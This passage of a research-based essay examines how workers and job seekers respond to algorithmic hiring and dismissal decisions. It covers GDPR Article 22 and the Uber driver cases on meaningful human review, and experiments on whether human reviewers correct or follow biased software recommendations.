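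The experiment may be better evidence for clear rules than for software, because it varied the rule as well as the decision-maker. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while the boss could dismiss either one for any reason. A worker dismissed by the algorithm therefore knew why, but one dismissed by the boss could suspect a worse reason. If the boss had to follow the same productivity rule, much of the difference might disappear, and an algorithm with a hidden formula might provoke more anger.

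It is relevant to at-will employment, where a real boss has much the same freedom. Workers there would sometimes have good reason to suspect spite. Participants in the Bankins experiment also raised the possibility of bias more often when a manager had decided, and one mentioned managers who "play favorites regardless of the data".

People may be less angry at software without feeling more respected by it, though. People resent someone who could have treated them better and chose not to, so a parking meter may frustrate them but doesn't usually make them feel slighted. About 13% of the points that participants in the Bankins study made about software were that it had been neither respectful nor disrespectful, or neither fair nor unfair, and some participants thought it could not be either. A worker dismissed by software may be calmer because there is nobody to be angry with. Some would say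 this spares the worker an insult, and others that it leaves them with nobody to hold responsible.

People can object to algorithmic personnel decisions even when they aren't affected. Across five experiments in *When the Automated fire Backfires*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that consumers thought a company less ethical when it used algorithms rather than managers to make these decisions. Consumers saw relying on data as a breach of the company's duty to treat employees with respect, and they objected even when the algorithm made better decisions. The effect was weaker when the algorithm only assisted a human, when the company presented the change as being for its employees' benefit, and among consumers who readily accept large differences in power between people.

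This is the most direct evidence that people find the choice to use software disrespectful, and not only its mistakes. But consumers reading about a company have no particular boss to fear and can imagine that the software replaced a considerate manager, whereas dismissed workers in the laboratory had to deal with an actual boss. The benefit of presenting the change well is also a reason for caution, because a company that adopted software to cut costs could still say it did so for its employees.

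### When the job was real

The largest experiment with real stakes, reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), studied job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.) Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. A random draw sent 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer, which told them at the start that it was an AI, and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. In all three groups a human recruiter read or listened to the interview afterwards and decided whether to offer a job, and applicants knew this.

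Of the applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. The share was 82% among applicants who dealt with the firm remotely and 69% among those who went to an office.

Applicants randomly assigned to an AI interviewer didn't seem to feel worse treated. In a survey after the interview, they rated its fairness about the same as applicants interviewed by a recruiter did, and they were as likely to feel that the interviewer valued their time. They found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by recruiters). They also received offers slightly more often (9.7% compared with 8.7%) and accepted them at a similar rate.

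Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and those the AI had annoyed may have been less likely to. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and in another 7% the technology failed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labor market and one family of jobs.

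Convenience probably explains much of the 78%. The AI could interview applicants at any time, even straight after the invitation, while recruiters took longer to reach them. Applicants may also have picked whichever interviewer they expected to impress. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language against 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. Choosing the AI for either reason does not show that applicants felt more respected by it, only that an earlier interview or a better chance of success mattered more to them than any respect a human interviewer offered.

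Attitudes to AI made a modest difference to which interviewer people chose. Among survey respondents who could choose, 77% of those who expected AI to be good for them at work picked the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them.

Recruiters made every decision in this experiment. It shows that most of these applicants didn't mind telling their story to software when a person would judge it. For a dismissal hearing, that might support letting software take Marta's account of the queue and pass it to her manager. The experiment doesn't show how applicants would have felt if the AI had also rejected them.

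*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a 2024 field experiment in which people doing paid tasks on Mechanical Turk worked under either an AI manager or a human one. Performance, motivation, sense of fairness and willingness to continue did not differ significantly between the two groups. Yet people surveyed by the same researchers strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. One explanation is that people are poor at predicting how they will feel. Another is that survey respondents had more to lose in mind, since they may have pictured their own boss of ten years, while someone doing small online tasks for strangers hardly has a relationship with a manager.

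Some job seekers have concerns about automated screening. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), participants described automated rejection as a new barrier because it kept them from reaching a person who might consider their application in context. One thought that a human might overlook a badly formatted résumé but that AI "will not listen like that". Participants also believed that software judges layout and images, which they could not fully check themselves. Some of these beliefs about how screening works may be wrong, but the participants had recently applied for jobs and had a specific reason to want a human reader.

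### How much is a human worth to an applicant?

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two in three said they would not want to apply to a company that uses AI to help make them. Polls like these don't measure what people would give up to have a human decide.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, who cite those polls, did ask. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which of the two they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that people chose a system:

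| Change to the hiring system | Rise in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first, then a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
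| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

These applicants valued having a human decide about as much as a very large gain in accuracy, and more than either a right of appeal or an opt-out. This gives some support to the claim that workers want more than a correct decision.

People valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%, and the same was true of the opt-out and the audit. If applicants wanted an appeal only to catch mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. People valued a human decision-maker at about 29 points when the error rate was 10% or 20%, and somewhat less when it was 30%.

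People might respond this way because they see a human decision or an appeal as a mark of respect. They might also distrust companies in general, or doubt that appealing to a company with a bad system would help, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Even the best system wrongly rejected a tenth of qualified applicants, so everyone also had a practical reason to want a person to check.

Applicants hardly distinguished between AI making suggestions to a human who decides and AI screening applications before a human decides, preferring the first by only three points. Yet the human can see every application in the first arrangement, while in the second the human never sees those the AI rejects, like the 460 people out of 500 whom the employer's software turned away. Applicants may have pictured themselves among those who got through, or perhaps the words "human decides" reassured them and they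 didn't think about who would reach that human. Either way, an employer could win most of the approval by screening with AI first, while giving most applicants no human consideration.

The American job seekers made hypothetical choices, and choosing a human had no downside, such as a longer wait. They were also choosing who would decide, not who would conduct the interview. In the Philippines, asking for a human interviewer could mean waiting longer, and most applicants didn't ask. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. A person could sensibly take an earlier interview with an AI and still want a recruiter to make the decision.

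Wang and colleagues found little evidence that the American preference varied with age, gender or previous experience of being evaluated by AI. When asked about real employers, participants rated their willingness to apply to those using AI at 3.24 on a five-point scale, but rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. People who need work apply to companies whose methods they dislike, so a steady flow of applications doesn't show that applicants feel respected.

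### What feelings show about status

Bankins and colleagues asked whether the decision-maker, whether a manager or an algorithm, had treated people with dignity. Susienka argues instead that the people in charge fail to respect a worker when they leave a grave decision to software. A participant who wrote that an algorithm can't disrespect anyone might agree with her completely, but the questionnaire would record a neutral answer. Asking workers whether the company had respected them would fit her argument better. Yan and colleagues asked something like this, and the answers favor her, but the respondents were consumers, not workers.

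The effect of the result is a bigger problem for treating these feelings as evidence of status. Whether Triton respected its employees can't depend on who got the bonus, yet the employees' ratings did. One reply is that bad news makes people look harder at how a decision was made. Wang and colleagues cite research from 1996 which found that fair procedures matter most to people who get bad results. On that view, the promoted worker's rating is the unreliable one, because contented people stop asking questions. This is plausible, but participants who got bad news criticized the same kinds of data that others praised, which looks more like disappointment than closer attention.

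People can also feel respected by a procedure that does them no good. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which people judged a procedure fairer if they had their say, even when it was too late to change the decision. An employer could therefore make workers feel better by holding a hearing after software had already made the decision. French law requires the interview to come before any decision, and it would be a mistake to relax that rule just because workers were equally satisfied with a later interview.

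Whether people feel respected matters even if it doesn't settle whether a decision respects their equal worth. Feeling treated like an object is unpleasant, so an employer has a reason to avoid causing that feeling even if nobody has been wronged. That reason can be weighed against cost and accuracy, and it would weaken if people stopped minding, whereas a claim based on equal worth would not weaken in that way. Defenders of such a claim can't cite current surveys as proof of it and then dismiss later ones if the answers change.

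Averages are also a poor guide to what an employer owes a particular person. In the Philippine experiment, 22% of the applicants who made a choice wanted a human recruiter. Some probably expected to do better that way, and others may have had a reason similar to that of the blind job seekers, who thought a person would see past the formatting. The 78% who preferred the AI have shown that an employer may offer it, but they can't waive any claim the others may have to a human recruiter.

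## When does human review count as more than a formality?

A company can claim that a human makes decisions about its workers simply by having somebody press "approve". The GDPR gives companies a strong reason to do this, because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a person played a meaningful part in closing a driver's account, the company doesn't need to qualify for one of the article's exceptions or provide its safeguards. Regulators and courts therefore have to distinguish real review from nominal approval. In employment, their fullest attempts to do so concern the ride-hailing company Uber.

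### What a reviewer has to be able to do

In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities warned companies against "fabricating human involvement" to escape Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, restates the core of their test, which is that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have some actual influence on the result. For Marta's supervisor, the four requirements would mean roughly this:

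- **Authority.** He can refuse to issue the warning. If head office marks him down for every refusal, he has this power only in name.
- **Competence.** He understands what the points measure and how the software counts them. If the warehouse replaces the points with a trained model that reports only "attendance risk: high", even a conscientious supervisor has little to assess.
- **All relevant data.** He looks beyond the score, at the gate records, the delivery schedule and whatever Marta has to say.
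- **Influence.** His involvement makes some difference to who gets a warning. The authorities' example of failure is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without affecting the outcome.

A supervisor who approves thirty warnings in one morning may have full authority and know the badge reader well, but his review is a formality because he uses neither his authority nor his knowledge.

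The test has an odd result when a rule is fixed. If a clerk counts Marta's late arrivals on paper and has no power to depart from the rule, the warning isn't automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. If software does the counting and the same clerk signs the result, he fails the test for lack of authority and the warning is a solely automated decision, even though Marta is no better off in one case than in the other.

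The timing of the review also matters. If the supervisor considers Marta's case before the warning takes effect, the decision is not solely automated. If the software issues the warning and a personnel officer looks at it a week later because Marta objected, the warning was solely automated when it took effect. The company then needs one of Article 22's exceptions, and the officer's review is one of the safeguards it owes her. So a good appeals process doesn't by itself take a decision outside Article 22.

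### When a score is already the decision

A company may also say that its software only produces a score and that people decide how to use it. The German credit-scoring company SCHUFA argued this before the EU's Court of Justice, in the case that established Article 22 as a prohibition. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and said the banks made the decisions. The German court handling her complaint found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

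In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

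The same reasoning applies to much hiring software. Suppose a vendor scores 500 applicants, and the employer's recruiter rejects everyone below 60 without reading further. The recruiter formally makes each rejection, but the vendor's score probably counts as the decision, so both companies may have duties under Article 22. The law is less clear when one company both scores and rejects applicants, because the gap that worried the Court mostly disappears. A judge might still ask how strongly the recruiter relied on the score, since an employer could otherwise avoid the ruling by building its own software.

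The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. Before the SCHUFA ruling, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021) that Article 22 arguably did not apply when a bank employee refused a loan on an AI system's recommendation, and they asked courts to clarify when it does. The ruling extends protection, but it leaves a hard case. A recruiter who reads every application carefully may still agree with the score 98% of the time because the score is good, so agreement alone doesn't prove reliance. It would help to know what she does when the score is wrong, which an employer can find out only by checking.

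### The reviewers in Krakow

In October 2020 the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. The case concerned three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). For one driver, Uber's systems had detected irregular trips that the company associated with fraud.

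In an earlier, separate case, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber in February 2021 to reinstate six drivers and compensate them, as ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate 'robo-fired' drivers* reports. One of them had also lost a license to carry passengers because Uber had told Transport for London about the dismissal, and a London court had to order the regulator to restore the license. But the Amsterdam ruling was a default judgment, made without a defense from Uber, so it shows little about how Uber closed accounts.

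Uber did defend itself in the case of the four drivers, and in March 2021 it won. It told the District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court found that this was "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

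The drivers lost mainly because they had not contested Uber's description of its team. Gellert and colleagues explain that a Dutch civil court treats uncontested statements as proven. They thought the case was clear-cut because a whole team had decided. That seems too generous, because two people could each approve a closure in ten seconds, and requiring them to agree doesn't show a court what either of them looked at.

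The court also refused the drivers an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a solely automated decision, but the court had found human involvement. A driver who suspects that nobody really reviewed the case needs to know how software and staff reached the decision, but has no right to that information until a court accepts that nobody meaningfully reviewed it.

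On the same day the court ruled on Ola, a rival ride-hailing company whose software fined drivers for rides it classed as invalid, with no person involved. The fines affected what drivers were owed under their agreements with Ola. The court therefore ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria and the role of each, so that they could check whether the fines were correct. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had recognized a right to such an explanation before. The court did not extend the right to Ola's earnings profiles, its detection of irregularities or its allocation of trips, because the drivers had not shown that these affected them significantly enough.

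On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in three rulings. In the case of the four drivers, Uber described its process in more detail, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyze facts beyond the software's output. As described, this process comes close to meeting the authorities' test.

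The judges wanted to know what the team had done in practice. Uber said that staff in Krakow investigated every case by hand, but the court held that Uber had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber could not give examples or numbers of cases that the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with the driver after a warning and a temporary block. It also did not explain how the staff had influenced the decisions. Its privacy notice at the time gave closing accounts for fraud as an example of automated decision-making.

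Three of the four drivers, plaintiffs 1, 2 and 4, succeeded. Uber's messages to them didn't specify what they had done, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted them or let them give their side. Plaintiff 3 lost because Uber's message described the conduct it objected to, and nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with the driver before closing the account. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

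An interview is good evidence that somebody considered the driver's account of events, which no fraud signal contains. It is weaker evidence that the interviewer had the authority to change the outcome, and a company could start telephoning every driver and still close their accounts. Plaintiff 3 seems to have lost for much the same reason that all four drivers lost in 2021, which was not disputing something Uber said about its own process.

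Published summaries of the ruling contradict one another. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the criticism of the Krakow team but then states that the court found meaningful human intervention in every case, which was the lower court's finding. It also numbers the ruling 796 and gives the number 793 to a ruling from the same day on drivers' access to their data. Metikoš cites a paragraph of 793 for the court's refusal of one driver's request, which fits plaintiff 3, so 793 is almost certainly the ruling on closed accounts. The union exaggerates in the other direction when it writes that the court found the human review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act", because the court found only that Uber had failed to prove it was more than that. Staff in Krakow may have studied some of these cases carefully, but Uber either kept no evidence of it or did not produce any.

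In the other two rulings, the court extended the drivers' right to information to systems that allocate rides, set prices and score drivers for fraud risk, even though none of these directly ends anyone's work. It held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, since Uber and Ola could disclose part of the information. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under that ruling, a company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

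Metikoš objects to the part of the appeal rulings that limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in 2020 where a person was involved. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because people also have an interest in understanding software that played a crucial part in a human's decision. That reading would also help a driver who can't prove that a review was nominal without first learning how the review worked.

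### Penalty payments

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each carried. Uber sent more information about its human reviewers, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The company disclosed nothing about the profiling and argued again that people had made the decisions.

On October 5, 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber owed €4,000 for each day of delay, a total of €584,000 after 146 days. The judge refused to cap the payments and suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business. A driver who wins such a case can still wait months for an explanation while the account stays closed.

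### The fine of €824.99 million

While these cases went through the courts, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained in 2020 to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of French Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824.99 million for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

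The Dutch authority's findings differ according to why Uber closed an account and for how long:

| | What the authority found | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, temporary closure | Software closed accounts with no person involved | Closures were usually brief, and the practice ended in 2021 |
| Suspected fraud, permanent closure | Not among the violations that the CNIL lists | A person always reviewed the case first |
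| Low ratings, temporary closure | Software closed accounts with no person involved | Closures based on ratings ended in 2022 |
| Low ratings, permanent closure | Software sometimes closed accounts for good | Uber never automated permanent closures |

The software could flag a driver for suspected fraud if the driver seemed to have taken a long detour to raise the fare or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives Uber's response and quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, saying that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

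The fine doesn't seem to cover permanent closures for fraud, which the Court of Appeal ruled against in 2023. The two findings are compatible. Uber lost the civil case because it couldn't substantiate what it said about three particular closures, whereas a regulator has to prove a violation before it can punish a company. Uber may have reviewed many fraud cases properly and still lacked evidence that it had done so in those three.

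Temporary closures raise a harder question than permanent ones. A platform that suspects fraud, or receives a report that a driver has threatened a passenger, has a good reason to act before anyone can investigate. Uber argues that its suspensions were usually short and that a person reviewed the case before any permanent closure. But that review came after the driver had stopped earning. Whether a suspension affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 depends on its length and on how much the person relies on the income. An hour offline probably wouldn't, but Stephen Normandin's 26 days without income from Amazon Flex clearly would. A company could reduce the dispute by letting software suspend an account for a short, fixed time, after which the account reopens unless a person has decided to keep it closed.

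Low ratings, by contrast, build up over weeks and rarely call for action within minutes. A reviewer also has more to consider than the average. A driver who works late on Saturdays may carry more drunk and irritable passengers than one who works weekday mornings, and a handful of one-star ratings may all come from a day when the road to the airport was closed. A reviewer who is only allowed to confirm that the average is below the limit has no influence on the result and would fail the test.

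Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected. By its count, it deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of them, but that comparison is misleading because the count excludes other years and every driver whom software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the amount on Uber's turnover in 2025. Spending an hour on each of the 126 cases would have taken one employee about three weeks, so Uber can hardly say that reviewing them was impractical. If people did review them, as Uber maintains, the company should be able to produce the records on appeal.

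Uber has appealed. On October 8, 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that no court had yet given a final decision and that Uber had stopped the violations. Uber says its policies now include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

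Another class action, brought by the foundation WIE International, concerns pay. In a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses who is offered it. If the claim succeeds, Article 22 would cover thousands of small decisions a day that nobody could review one by one, and Uber would need an exception or a different system. Drivers turn to data protection law partly because employment law may not cover them. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat Uber's drivers as employees as a group, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling*.

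### What a company would have to show

The Uber cases suggest that a description of the review process is weak evidence once a worker contests it. Uber had a specialist team, written protocols and a rule that two people must agree, and it still lost to three drivers. A company in its position would need evidence of what its reviewers actually did, most of which must exist before the dispute begins.

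The most useful evidence is a record of each case. It should show which files the reviewer opened, how long the review took and whom the reviewer contacted, and give reasons in the reviewer's own words that refer to something other than the score. For Marta, either "checked gate log, four late arrivals due to queue, warning refused" or "checked gate log, no queue on these dates, spoke to worker, warning confirmed" would show that the review was more than a formality. If thirty warnings carry the same sentence and the system logged all the approvals within five minutes, the record proves that the review was only a formality.

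The record should also show that the worker had a chance to respond before the decision took effect, and that someone dealt with the response. This separated plaintiff 3 from the other three drivers. Sending a form message and waiting for a reply is less than holding an interview, but it is more than Uber could show it did for the other three.

A company also needs to show that reviewers can reject the software's proposals. Written authority helps, but examples of refusals are more convincing. A small number of reviews doesn't prove much either way. If one in twenty proposals is wrong, a reviewer who checks thirty has a 21% chance of seeing no mistakes, so a supervisor who refused none of thirty proposed warnings may have done the job well. Over 6,000 proposals, a perfect reviewer should refuse about 300. If a platform's staff refused none of that many, either the software made almost no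 mistakes or the staff weren't checking, and the platform would have to explain which.

A company can test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to the queue, such as an absence warning for a worker who was on approved leave, and counting how many they catch. This would be better than setting a target for refusals, which reviewers could meet by refusing cases at random. A company that ran the test regularly could tell a court how good its reviewers are at catching mistakes. Few managers would welcome the test, because it might show that their reviewers catch nothing.

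Finally, reviewers must understand the software well enough to question its output. A company that tells a court it can't explain why its model flagged a driver has more or less admitted that its reviewers couldn't have known either. Trade secrecy doesn't justify keeping reviewers uninformed, because the company can share its secrets with its own staff. If it withholds them, the reviewers see only a label such as "fraud risk: high" and can't consider all the relevant data.

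A court can use such records to check that someone with the power to refuse looked at the worker's own circumstances before the decision took effect. It could not have checked this under the March 2021 approach, where the drivers' failure to contest Uber's description settled the question. The records still can't show that a reviewer cared about the worker or felt the weight of the decision, as Susienka would want.

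## Do human reviewers change what software recommends?

Companies can't easily tell whether a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software is doing the job badly, because nobody has a list of the correct decisions. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the recommendations themselves, with a known fault, and observing how people respond.

### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth plainly lacked the qualifications. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to choose two men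 from one group and one from the other.

The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, participants saw advice they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had scripted it. In one round the advice was balanced, in another it favored one group about as strongly as real language models had in the researchers' tests, and in the remaining round it recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

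The table shows how often the advice favored white applicants, and the estimated chance that participants then chose two white men and one other:

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Leaned toward white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
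| Leaned toward the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the advice favored one group, participants favored that group by nearly the same amount. They departed from the advice significantly only when it was completely one-sided, and even then they followed it 85 to 91% of the time. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were about 45% less likely to favor white applicants for the well-paid jobs when it recommended only the other group. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told HR Dive that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

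Any one participant could reasonably have used the advice to break a tie, since the four qualified applicants were equally good and time was limited. Each participant saw completely one-sided advice only once, so there was no pattern to notice. Some participants also weren't trying very hard. Participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of the rounds, which the researchers excluded from the analysis.

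But the experiment does show a limit on what a reviewer can see. A recruiter who picks whichever of two good applicants the software ranks higher has made no mistake that anyone could point to, yet a thousand such choices can shut out a whole group. Taking more care over each case wouldn't reveal this, so somebody has to count the results across many cases.

### Professionals at their own work

People paid $8.65 to screen imaginary applicants may not behave like people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence) and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found none all tested experts on work like their own.

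For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Those in human resources chose between pairs of real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and they earned more if a person they chose had completed more sums. About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a program that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored both. The researchers told them which kind of program they had.

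These professionals hardly deferred to the program. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the program, and they were no more inclined to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one.

Even this weak influence changed whom professionals favored. Professionals working alone favored women and Germans. The fair program removed the preference for women but didn't reduce bias by nationality. The discriminatory program turned the preference for women into one for men and led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

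Human reviewers can make decisions worse. The professionals departed from the fair program partly to suit their own preferences, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians preferred Italians. Huq's probation officers similarly made predictions worse by overriding a scoring tool. If a program picks the better of two applicants 80% of the time, and a reviewer overrules it in 45% of cases for reasons unrelated to who is better, the two together choose correctly 53% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin.

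People deferred too much to the software in one experiment and too little in the other. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes both tendencies in earlier research. People often discount an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake, even if it still does better than the alternative, and in other settings they miss errors they had the information to catch. Both experiments are limited because the reviewers mostly had the same few facts as the software, and a recruiter's experience is little help in guessing who is good at sums. Marta's supervisor knows about the queue at the gate, and neither experiment tested what reviewers do with knowledge like that.

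Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analyzed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. For each vacancy, recruiters search a database of résumés for people to contact. Software first offers them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip.

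Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so that 1 means equal treatment. If recruiters had simply contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves, and 0.85 for those who looked at the list and then searched further. In the second group, the ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.73 among the people whose entries they saw to 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted.

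The recruiters chose when to use the list, so they may have used it for different kinds of vacancy. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the software's top candidates were about as skewed for those vacancies (0.71) as for all of them. Equal rates also don't show that the recruiters contacted the right people, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

The Danish recruiters had advantages that the American participants lacked. They were doing their own jobs, their search results hid names and photographs, and they weren't approving a decision the software had already made. They could also add candidates the software had missed, and these had a ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for those taken from its list. A supervisor who can only click "approve" or "reject" can't add alternatives.

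### Why reviewers go along

Some deference is sensible. Suppose the warehouse's software is wrong about one warning in twenty, and checking a warning properly takes twenty minutes. Marta's supervisor would spend an average of nearly seven hours finding each mistake. After a few days of finding nothing, most people would start to skim. Deference becomes dangerous when reviewers stop trusting what they can see for themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer, so some must have abandoned a correct diagnosis.

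Time pressure and targets also encourage supervisors to approve what the software recommends. Approving thirty warnings unread takes about five minutes, while checking all thirty takes ten hours. If the warehouse judges supervisors by the number of cases they close, they have a reason to approve warnings unread even if nobody tells them to. Former Amazon managers gave a similar explanation for their hasty reviews of Flex drivers.

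Reviewers may also lack the information they need to disagree with the software. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025, most of whom said they made the hiring decisions themselves. But generative AI had often written the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and had then summarized the candidates' answers. One recruiter passed the summaries to hiring managers and said people very rarely looked at the transcripts. Hiring managers who read only a summary cannot consider what the software left out, however carefully they read.

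Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to. Surati and colleagues also heard that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills they would need to judge applicants without AI. They interviewed few people and found most of them by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn, so their study can't show how common any of this is or whether it changed who got hired.

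Reviewers also risk more blame when they disagree with the software. If Marta's supervisor approves a false warning, he can say that the software proposed it, but if he refuses a warning and she is late again, he alone is responsible for the refusal. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study afterwards and found that they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override software, and they complained that nobody told them whether their choices or the software's had turned out well.

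*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out a further difficulty for reviewers whose job is to catch unfair decisions. To judge that a decision is biased, they must know what the unbiased decision would have been.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by helping governments justify using faulty software. He would require agencies to show that human oversight works before relying on it. That seems a fair demand to make of employers too, though the Danish results suggest that some could meet it.

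### A person for show

If reviewers rarely change the software's recommendations, critics can say that the human is there for show. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish actual human involvement in a decision from the appearance of it, since either can exist without the other.

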